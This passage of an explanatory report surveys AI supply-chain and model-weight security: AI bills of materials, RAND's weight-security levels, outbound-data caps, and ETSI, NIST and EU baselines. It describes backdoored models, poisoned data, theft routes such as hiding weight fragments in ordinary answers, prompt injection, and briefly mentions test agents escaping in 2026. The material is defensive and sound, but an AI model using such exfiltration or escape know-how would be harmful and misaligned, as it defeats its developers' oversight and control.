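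| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's contents, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts and known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The working group calls the elements "not mandatory" and says they create no standards or laws, although some countries already impose overlapping legal duties.

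The G7 elements supplement the general ones for all software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updates a US list from 2021. The US cybersecurity agency published it with 17 partner organisations on 29 July. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the parts list itself, and the G7's metadata cluster includes all nine. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, hash and dependencies. CISA notes that AI systems may need further information and refers readers to the G7 document instead of adding fields of its own.

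The biggest change from 2021 is probably the coverage. The old version required only the packages a program needs directly, while the new one includes transitive dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack with 11,508 transitive packages, and filling in eight fields for each would take about 92,000 entries. That is too many to write or read by hand, so both documents call for machine-readable formats. The two common ones, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets.

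CISA also wants whoever writes a list to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld. This distinction is important for AI because suppliers often know what a model was trained on but choose not to say.

### A list for the contracts assistant

Suppose the company with the contracts assistant downloads its base model, trains an adapter on its own material, builds an index of its supplier contracts and connects an outside currency converter. The main entries might look like this, with invented names:

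| | Base model | Adapter | Document index | Currency converter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Alder-8B, 2.1 | Contracts adapter, 1.4 | Contracts index, 2 November 2026 | Ratewell, version unknown |
| Producer | Alder Labs | The company | The company | Ratewell Ltd |
| Hash | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded for this version | Unknown |
| Made from | Withheld | Alder-8B 2.1 | Supplier contracts, processed by the search model Wren 1.0 | Unknown |
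| Data | "Web text and licensed archives", dataset names withheld | 6,000 questions and answers written by staff | 41,000 passages, confidential | Receives amounts and currencies |

The base model and the adapter belong in the models cluster, and their training data belongs among the datasets. The search model needs its own entry in the models cluster. The index fits under the system's components, where the G7 text mentions databases. The converter appears in the description of data flows because the assistant sends it data over the internet. A full list would also link to a general SBOM for the inference engine and the packages it needs.

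The entries are most complete for the adapter and the index, because the company made both. The company knows which base model it has, but not exactly what went into that model. It can describe what it sends to the converter, but can't examine the receiving program.

The index raises a different problem because it changes whenever a new contract arrives. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every new software version. If contracts arrive daily, a complete list would be out of date within a day. The company could generate a new list automatically each time it rebuilds the index, or record the index's source and search model once and log the individual documents elsewhere. The second option seems more practical, provided that someone can still find out what the index contained on a given day.

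The parts list has no separate entry for a system's degree of autonomy, which would help to judge how much damage a compromise could do. The working group considered adding one but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. Two assistants with the same parts can therefore have nearly identical lists, even if one only answers questions and the other can also approve payments.

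### When a component turns out to be bad

A list like this is useful when someone reports a problem, but how much the company can find out depends on which part is affected.

If the report concerns a software package, the company searches its SBOMs for the name and version. Within minutes, it knows which of its systems contain the package and which other packages brought it in. Searching 200 systems by hand, at two hours each, would take 400 hours. Chaudhuri and colleagues recall that Log4j, a logging package with a severe flaw, was sometimes buried twelve layers deep in other software. The software's producer can also publish a machine-readable notice of whether its product is affected, since a program may contain a flawed package without using the flawed part.

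The search only works if the list describes what was installed. If a company's pipeline installed one of the malicious LiteLLM versions at noon on 24 March and a clean version the next day, only an SBOM made for the noon build would list the malicious one, and the company would need to have kept that SBOM. The list also wouldn't show whether the malware ran or which credentials it stole, so the company would need logs to find out.

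An SBOM normally leaves out tools used only to build or check a program. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner that was not part of LiteLLM, so a search for Trivy in LiteLLM's list of components would have found nothing. A provenance record can include such tools, which is one reason Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer signed provenance to a separate parts list for AI. They argued in 2024 that signed provenance could hold the list's supply-chain information and the model's documentation could hold the rest, but said they might change their minds.

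Suppose Alder Labs announces that someone planted a backdoor in Alder-8B 2.1. The company immediately finds the assistant and every adapter whose recorded origin is Alder-8B, including any in projects whose names don't mention Alder. Cesarano and Monperrus had found this kind of ancestry missing from existing lists. The G7 text includes it, but as part of a general description of the model. If a developer writes the ancestry as ordinary prose, software may not find it.

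A search by hash alone would miss some copies. If an engineer stores the model at lower precision or converts it from pickle to safetensors, the new files have different hashes but may still contain any backdoor from the original. The company can find these copies only if the engineer recorded where they came from.

If the problem lies in a dataset, the company may learn nothing. For example, if researchers discover poisoned pages in a popular web collection, the company can't tell whether its model trained on them, because Alder Labs has withheld the names of its datasets. CISA says that the recipient of a complete SBOM should be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. The recipient can't conclude this if a relevant entry is marked "unknown" or "withheld", though the entry still shows which supplier to ask.

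The list shows which assistants use the currency converter and what they send it. If Ratewell reports a break-in, the company can disconnect the converter within minutes and work out what kind of information the intruder might have seen. The company can't tell whether Ratewell's servers contain a bad package until Ratewell says so, or whether the converter's behaviour changed last week.

A signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't remove these gaps. CISA treats whether the list is accurate and complete as a separate question. For ordinary software, a customer can scan the finished program for packages that the list leaves out. No comparable scan reliably reveals which datasets a model was trained on, so customers must rely much more on the supplier's honesty.

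The G7 group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own to improve security. It has to feed into tools that compare it with reports of new flaws. If the company checked the list only at audits, it would get none of the quick answers described above.

### Why suppliers and buyers hesitate

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examines why parts lists for AI are not yet common. Several companies sell tools that produce them, at least two open-source projects offer similar tools, and more than one large contractor claims to keep such lists internally. Part of the problem is that suppliers have little reason to invest in a list that few customers request, and customers find it hard to request one while nobody agrees on its contents.

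Secrecy is another obstacle. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets, so this information is most often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep these fields in the list anyway and have suppliers state that they are leaving them blank. They hope that visible gaps and customer pressure will gradually change what suppliers consider normal.

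This might work for a large customer such as a government, which can threaten to buy elsewhere. A small company has little influence over a leading AI developer and will probably accept the blank fields. It could still ask narrower questions. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid models trained on data collected without privacy protection. The supplier could have an outside assessor confirm that its model meets this requirement without revealing the datasets.

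They also argue that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum because nobody has to follow it, that some of its elements are too vague, and that too few people outside government helped to write it. The complaint about vagueness is the most convincing. One supplier might write "encryption and access controls" under "security controls", and another might attach forty pages. Both would have filled in the field, but a customer's software couldn't compare the answers.

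The complaint that the G7 list is voluntary is weaker, because CISA's general list creates no new requirements either, and buyers can make a voluntary list binding by writing it into their contracts. Friedman led work on SBOMs in the US government for years, and the open process he and Leiserson recommend closely resembles the one behind the 2021 list. He therefore has relevant experience, but also a reason to favour that approach.

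Friedman and Leiserson offer 21 fields for models and datasets as a starting point, to be combined with a full SBOM. They give more attention than the G7 does to data that a model looks up while working, such as the contracts index. They also admit that even a good list describes a system's components, not what the system does at a given moment. An agent may start other agents, give them some of its access, connect to new tools and shut everything down an hour later, and no list made in advance would show this.

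To end the mutual waiting, the memo proposes working on both sides at once. Buyers would first require suppliers only to keep an inventory of their models, datasets, software and tools, and to answer questions about it when a new threat appears. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. Meanwhile, companies, researchers and governments would agree on a common set of fields. The memo's sample legislation allows 540 days to agree on the fields and another 180 days to make the list a condition of government contracts, or about two years.

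The first step is weak because the customer sees only the supplier's answers, not the inventory. A supplier could claim to have an inventory and start searching by hand after the first urgent question. Contracts can penalize false claims, but usually only after the harm is done. Before signing the contract, a customer could test the claim by asking which of the supplier's products contain a particular harmless package. A supplier with a working inventory should be able to answer the same day.

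## RAND's security levels for model weights

A signature shows whether someone has changed a model, but not whether someone has copied its weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged. For a developer that sells access to a secret model, theft can be worse than damage, because the developer can restore a damaged file from a backup.

### Why a theft is permanent

A company can cancel a stolen password but not a stolen copy of its model's weights, because the copy runs without any contact with the developer and the thief can duplicate it at will. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model leaked in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of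 its models had leaked.

The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because filters and account bans work only on machines the developer controls. The model's training to refuse remains in a stolen copy, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that further training probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

Running a stolen model costs much less than training one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens. A thief also needs to know how the model's layers fit together, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

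### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and most of the others were security specialists. With their help, RAND defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights or get closer to them. It included a method if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for confidential cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

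RAND sorts the attack routes into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for example through a forgotten copy on a weaker server. The others are attacks specific to AI, supply-chain attacks, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical break-ins, and the use of people through bribery, extortion or planted job applicants. Some routes are inexpensive, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

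The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. A defence belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. If bribery scored 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 3 for criminal gangs, for example, defences against bribery would start at the third level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
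| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, multifactor login, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through programs that make copying hard, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks |
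| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, separate servers for the weights, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone |

*Confidential computing* keeps the weights in a protected area of the hardware even while the model runs. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on graphics processors.

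Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. From SL3 upward, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The levels are expert estimates, and RAND says they are not a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state. RAND suspects its scores for states are too low because most state operations never become public. The levels are therefore most useful for finding gaps, such as missing background checks at a company that has every other SL3 measure. Even a company with every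 SL4 measure can't be sure it would stop an intelligence agency.

### Slowing the copy

The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, which helps the defender. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second. If the company enforces the slower rate in hardware, for instance with a cable that can't carry more, even an intruder who controls all the software can't raise it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method.

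The delay is useful only if someone notices the theft in time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate a thief's chance of success as

(1 − p)^T,

where p is the chance that the defenders notice on any given day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 5%, a nine-day theft succeeds about 63% of the time. At one megabit a second the same theft takes about 93 days and succeeds less than 1% of the time.

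File size overstates the protection, however, because Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. That would cut the nine days to about 2 to 14 hours. Their best-supported result, a factor of 16, comes from a small model. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, and to set the cap accordingly.

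For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected machines each year to about 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes. Stealing all the weights at that rate would take 20 years, or 15 months if the thief compressed them by a factor of 16.

The experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful. Both views of the harm can be right, because it depends on the size of the cap. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a link of 10 megabits a second could serve 3.6 million users, but an allowance of 50 gigabytes a year could serve only about 4,600. Users who also want images or video need far more data. A developer could serve more users by running many separate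 groups of machines, each with its own allowance, but an intruder in several of them could collect a different part of the weights from each.

Developers can also send less data out of the protected area. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, and moving programs that need a lot of data into the protected area. Text compresses better than weights, so compressing the answers allows a tighter cap on outgoing data.

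### What a cap does not stop

A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, or a thief who finds another copy on a machine without a cap. It also protects small models poorly, since a 16-gigabyte model passes through a 10-megabit-per-second link in about three and a half hours. An intruder may not need to take the weights at all if using the model or tampering with it in place is enough.

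An attacker can slowly steal model weights by hiding pieces of them in seemingly ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for these hidden pieces and recommends that the server send messages only in response to incoming requests. Developers would also verify their customers' identities, since an attacker would need accounts to receive the pieces.

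*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines the methods that developers use to build better models. Between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Some are too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect, and an employee can give one away in a conversation or a conference talk. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, which restricts daily work more than locking up a file does.

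### Where developers stand

Anthropic described how it protects model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its own "ASL-3" standard. It reported more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access soon expires. Only approved programs run on company devices. Anthropic had also begun to cap outgoing traffic, but it called these caps "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough only over time.

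Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3. Both cover criminal groups and industrial spies, and neither covers states that target the company specifically, which RAND leaves to its two highest levels. However, RAND's level covers insiders in general, whereas Anthropic excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

These are Anthropic's own statements, and outsiders have confirmed only some of them. Auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and Anthropic holds several general security certificates. Neither the review nor the certificates show that the finished controls would stop the listed attackers. Anthropic says outside experts simulate attacks on its systems, but its report gives no results. Anthropic also says it is still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. 5.2% of its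 staff worked in security or related roles, and RAND asks for at least 5% at SL3.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic changed its commitments in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some protections, such as a RAND security level, now depend on other companies adopting them too, because Anthropic argues that it would otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, and objects that nothing in it requires Anthropic to reach that level itself. SL4 is therefore a conditional goal, and its inclusion in the policy is little evidence of Anthropic's present security.

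The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. Such reviews could verify some claims. The best evidence would be a published test in which a skilled outside team, given the system's code and an employee's login, tried to steal the weights. RAND includes such tests at SL3 but doesn't ask companies to publish the results.

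The only industry-wide estimate is informal. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few may have begun on SL4, but adds that none of this is public. The escapes of test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a reason not to take a developer's description of its barriers as proof that they work, although the escapes did not involve stolen weights.

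### The cost to research

Much of the popular software for finding faults in models or studying how they work needs full access to the weights, which RAND's SL3 prohibits on ordinary machines. SL3 also allows only about 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with capped output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people in total, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

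RAND proposes restricting how people use the weights more than who uses them. A researcher could send any program to the server that holds the weights, but get back no more than 400 kilobytes of results an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. For work that needs more output, the researcher could go to a room with no outside connection. Anthropic reports that its stricter reviews of code changes have not slowed its engineers much, partly because Claude helps with routine reviews.

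This reply is convincing up to about SL3. At SL4, every program on the sensitive machines needs a thorough security review, and RAND expects popular AI software to fail because it has so many dependencies. The developer would have to secure that software or write its own. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a service that has stopped working. Measures this demanding make sense only for models whose theft could do great harm. But some of them take years to build, so a developer that waits until it has such a model won't have them ready in time.

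### Open weights and copying through the interface

RAND's security levels leave out published models, whose weights no longer benefit from secrecy. Users of these models still need to know that the copy they download is genuine, which they can check with a signature. But publication is as irreversible as theft, so a developer has to keep the weights secret until it has decided whether the model is safe to release. Developers of open models usually also have unfinished models that they haven't tested yet, and those weights need to stay secret too.

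A harder problem is that customers can partly copy a secret model by asking it questions. In *model extraction*, someone calculates the weights from the model's answers. According to Brown and colleagues, researchers exactly recovered a simple classifier in 2016 and recovered the final layer of a much larger model in 2024. In *distillation*, someone trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. This doesn't reveal the weights, but it can transfer some of the first model's abilities. A cap on traffic doesn't prevent distillation, since the answers it uses are what the developer sells.

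RAND suggests limiting how fast each account can ask questions, looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and slightly altering the probabilities that some services report with each answer. It considers these defences less reliable than most of the others it suggests. A business with heavy legitimate use can look much like someone collecting training data, and strict limits would drive that business away.

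Distilled copies usually perform significantly worse than the original, and making one takes computing power and a great many questions, which the developer may notice. Protecting the weights is still worthwhile because a thief who steals them gets the whole model without that work. But the benefit is temporary, since public models were only months behind the leading closed ones in AISI's hacking tests.

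## Official security baselines for AI systems

RAND wrote its security levels for developers whose models are worth stealing. Most organisations that build or use AI have no such model, but they still need to know which protections to put in place first. Several public bodies have published *baselines*, or lists of minimum security measures, to help them decide. Most baselines are voluntary, but the EU has made some security duties law.

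### The supply chain, part by part

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on reviewing risks, quarantining outside data and testing whether models behave as expected. The guidance covers six kinds of component and gives risks and countermeasures for each.

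Training data can be used to poison a model, and it can also leak through the finished model. In a *membership inference* attack, for example, an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The agencies recommend removing or disguising personal details before training. They acknowledge that this doesn't prevent such attacks, but it reduces the personal information that attackers can find.

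Attackers can cut malware into pieces and hide them among a model's weights, where antivirus programs seldom look. Compressing or fine-tuning the model before use changes the weights, which can break the hidden code but often makes the model perform worse.

For software, the agencies warn of packages whose names imitate popular ones. They also mention an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024, so that people who installed it also unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency miner. They advise treating AI packages like any others by checking signatures, scanning for malware, keeping a software bill of materials (SBOM) and installing security updates.

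AI systems use new protocols to communicate with each other, which makes infrastructure more complicated and firewalls harder to manage. The agencies suggest putting administrators' connections on a separate network with its own logins and records. The drivers and *firmware* (software stored in the device) for AI chips also give attackers more to exploit. A company can require signed drivers and firmware, and use machines that check their startup software each time they boot.

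A company that uses a third-party service may assume the provider handles a certain protection, while the provider assumes the company does. A contract can specify who is responsible for each protection. It can also give the company the right to audit the provider and forbid the provider from training models on the company's data.

Two pieces of this advice are too optimistic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says safe file formats and weights-only loading rarely have significant downsides, but weights-only loading blocked more than a third of the harmless models in the test by Kellas and colleagues. It also suggests that users could build a model from its published components and confirm the result with a checksum, but the checksum wouldn't match because nobody can reproduce a training run exactly.

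The guidance is meant mainly for governments and large organisations. It lets each of them decide which measures to prioritise, so two companies could both follow it and have few protections in common.

### ETSI's 72 provisions

The standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is more specific about who must do what. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the UK government's voluntary code of practice and to earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI (2025) released the text as a technical specification in April 2025. It became a European standard, EN 304 223, in December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

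ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles contain 72 provisions, of which 49 include at least one requirement, marked by "shall", and 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". The standard covers generative AI but is not designed for academics who build systems purely for research.

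Most provisions name the party responsible. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *system operators* put it to use, and *data custodians* control the data it needs. The company with the contracts assistant has all three roles, because it trained an adapter, runs the assistant and controls the contracts. Its duties would include these:

- Before using the downloaded model, it has to repeat the evaluations itself, even if the model's maker has published good results.
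- It may give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems, and has to assess the risk of each.
- If it uses a poorly documented component, such as the outside currency converter, it has to justify the choice in writing and add protections.
- It has to tell employees how the assistant uses and stores their data, and warn them before it changes the model.
- When it retires the assistant, it has to delete the data and configuration securely.

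ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from abilities that a system doesn't need. For example, if the assistant only needs to read text, a model that also accepts images gives attackers another way to attack it.

The standard leaves some gaps by making some provisions recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("shall"). All six supply-chain provisions are requirements, but only one of the four on monitoring is. System operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could meet the standard without reading them. Developers must document where public training data came from, but ETSI only recommends recording each page's address and the date of collection. Without those details, a developer might be unable to tell whether its data included a known set of poisoned pages.

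Other requirements are too general to settle whether a company complies. ETSI requires developers and operators to follow "secure software supply chain processes", but does not say whether this includes pinning dependencies or using short-lived publishing credentials, two measures that mattered in the LiteLLM attack. It requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights, whereas RAND lists separate measures for five security levels. It also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but nobody knows how to make a language model withstand every prompt injection, so an assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough. ETSI acknowledges that more risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies.

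### NIST's two unfinished projects

NIST is writing two complementary documents. A profile will help organisations decide which security goals to pursue first, and a set of control overlays will specify security measures for different kinds of AI system.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists 106 desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft rates the priority of each outcome for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A rating of 1 means an organisation should typically act on that outcome first, and a 3 means the outcome is generally important but less urgent.

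For securing AI systems, for instance, communicating a system's intended use and known limits has a priority rating of 1, while ensuring that risk management reflects the organisation's mission has a rating of 3. Megas and colleagues describe these ratings as subjective, based on field observation, expert judgement or both. An organisation with different risks can reasonably order its priorities differently.

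Public comment on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the renamed project's page, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November.

The overlays have progressed less. They select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, NIST's existing control catalogue, for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned a public draft of the first overlay in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. In early December, NIST's project page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. A company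 with a generative assistant therefore still has to choose its own controls from the general catalogue.

The finished overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. According to MeriTalk, the overlays are written for organisations that already have ordinary safeguards such as access control and incident response. A small company without these safeguards would do better to build them first, because the overlays won't cover how to do so.

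### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its security duties cover only some systems and models. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the Article's further requirement that, where appropriate, protections include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

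The list doesn't include prompt injection by name. An attack like EchoLeak would probably count as an attack on confidentiality, and an applicant's hidden instruction to a recruiting program would probably count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

The EU postponed these duties through an amendment that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and migration must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and that systems built into products covered by EU product-safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. A program that ranks job applicants would thus fall under Article 15 from December 2027. The contracts assistant probably wouldn't fall under it.

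Article 15 gives little detail on how much security is enough. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, notes that the measures only have to suit the risks and circumstances. This flexibility is sensible because a program that marks school exams faces different attackers from one that checks travellers at a border, but it leaves makers unsure what an inspector will accept. The paragraph on how to measure the appropriate levels names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

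Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act set 2 August 2025 as the start date for this duty and allowed the Commission to impose fines starting a year later.

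Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs the safety and security chapter commits to naming the attackers it aims to keep out, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It also commits to protecting a model's weights until it publishes or deletes them. The code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable, since a thief could download the better model instead. As public models improve, the exemption will cover more models whose weights are secret.

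The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU regulation from 2024, covers products with software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must take care when they add components from other suppliers, list at least the direct dependencies in a software bill of materials (SBOM), test their products regularly and provide security updates. Under the regulation, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The regulation would normally cover an inference engine sold to businesses, but not an assistant that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company doesn't put the assistant on the market.

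The required SBOM need not include transitive dependencies, although CISA recommends including them. If a product installs LiteLLM through an agent framework, for example, a list of direct dependencies would show the framework but not LiteLLM.

### Eleven controls side by side

The table compares the documents on eleven controls. "Required" under ETSI means an organisation needs the control to meet a voluntary standard. The NIST column shows the measures Pillitteri and Vassilev listed against model poisoning, since the overlays are unfinished. Only the last column contains legal duties. It covers only Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), so a dash there doesn't rule out a duty elsewhere in EU law.

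| Control | Eight agencies | ETSI | NIST's example | Binding in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Advised | Required | – | CRA: SBOM of direct dependencies |
| Checks on suppliers | Advised | Required | Listed | CRA: care with outside components |
| Hashes or other integrity checks | Advised | Required for components shared with others | Listed | – |
| Record of training data sources | Advised | Required for public data | – | – |
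| Screening of data | Advised | Required | – | Article 15: measures against poisoning |
| Least privilege | Advised | Required | Listed | – |
| Security testing | Advised | Required before release | – | CRA: regular tests |
| Logs and monitoring | Advised | Logs required, analysis recommended | Listed | Article 15: measures to detect attacks |
| Incident response plan | Advised | Required | – | Article 15: measures to respond to attacks |
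| Security updates | Advised | Required where possible | Listed under no separate heading | CRA: updates |
| Secure disposal of data and models | – | Required | – | – |

The eight agencies and ETSI agree on ten of the eleven controls, so a company that meets ETSI's requirements has also done much of what the agencies advise. The documents share sources, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the UK's cybersecurity agency helped write the guidelines behind ETSI's standard and also put its name to the eight-agency guidance.

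The binding requirements are the least specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act names attacks that a high-risk system has to resist, but not the controls its maker should use. Meeting the ETSI standard may help a maker explain its choices to an inspector, but it doesn't appear to create a legal presumption that the system complies. The standard's Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation.

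Probably nothing in the last column applies to the company with the contracts assistant. The requirements in the other columns could still become binding on it if a large customer wrote ETSI's standard into a contract.

### New controls or old ones

The documents differ on how much AI changes security. ETSI justifies a separate standard by pointing to risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and to differences in how AI systems manage data. Pillitteri and Vassilev explained that NIST expects most controls for AI to resemble those for other software.

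The draft by Megas and colleagues offers a rough check on NIST's position. Wherever they found nothing special about AI, they wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". In the first eight of the 106 outcomes, this phrase appears four times for securing AI systems and seven times for resisting attackers who use AI. All eight concern governance, so these counts are weak evidence about technical controls. The additions for AI are also modest, such as telling users when a system makes mistakes and how to respond.

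The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice varies by component. It advises organisations to follow their existing processes for infrastructure and hardware, and to keep validating software components as they would any others. It lists eight kinds of measure for data and eleven for models. Some of these apply established methods to AI, such as computing the hash of a dataset. Others have no real counterpart in ordinary software security, such as *adversarial training*, in which a developer trains a model on deliberately misleading examples to make it harder to fool.

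Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. ETSI suggests limiting how often customers can query a model, to make it harder to reverse engineer. Web services have long limited how often users can send requests, though usually to prevent overload. An engineer could therefore call this an old control while a lawyer writing an AI standard could call it a new requirement, even though both would install the same limit.

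The documents are strictest about long-established controls. ETSI's standard requires inventories, access limits and incident plans, but only recommends monitoring a model's internal state for signs of an attack. This is reasonable, because a standard shouldn't demand a method that doesn't yet work reliably. But a company can meet every requirement and still have no dependable way to detect a backdoor or prevent a prompt injection.

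Most companies should therefore begin with the old controls, which cover more of the system and are ready to use. But they should not give an agent broad access just because they have completed a checklist. In their guide on AI agents, the six agencies similarly advise using agents only for low-risk tasks for now.

### Evidence that baselines work

Neither ETSI's standard nor the eight-agency guidance gives figures on how many organisations follow its measures or how many attacks those measures prevent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites surveys in which organisations reported data leaks, data poisoning and breaches of their AI systems. These surveys suggest that the threats are real, but not that organisations using the recommended controls are harmed less. The guidance also warns that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work.

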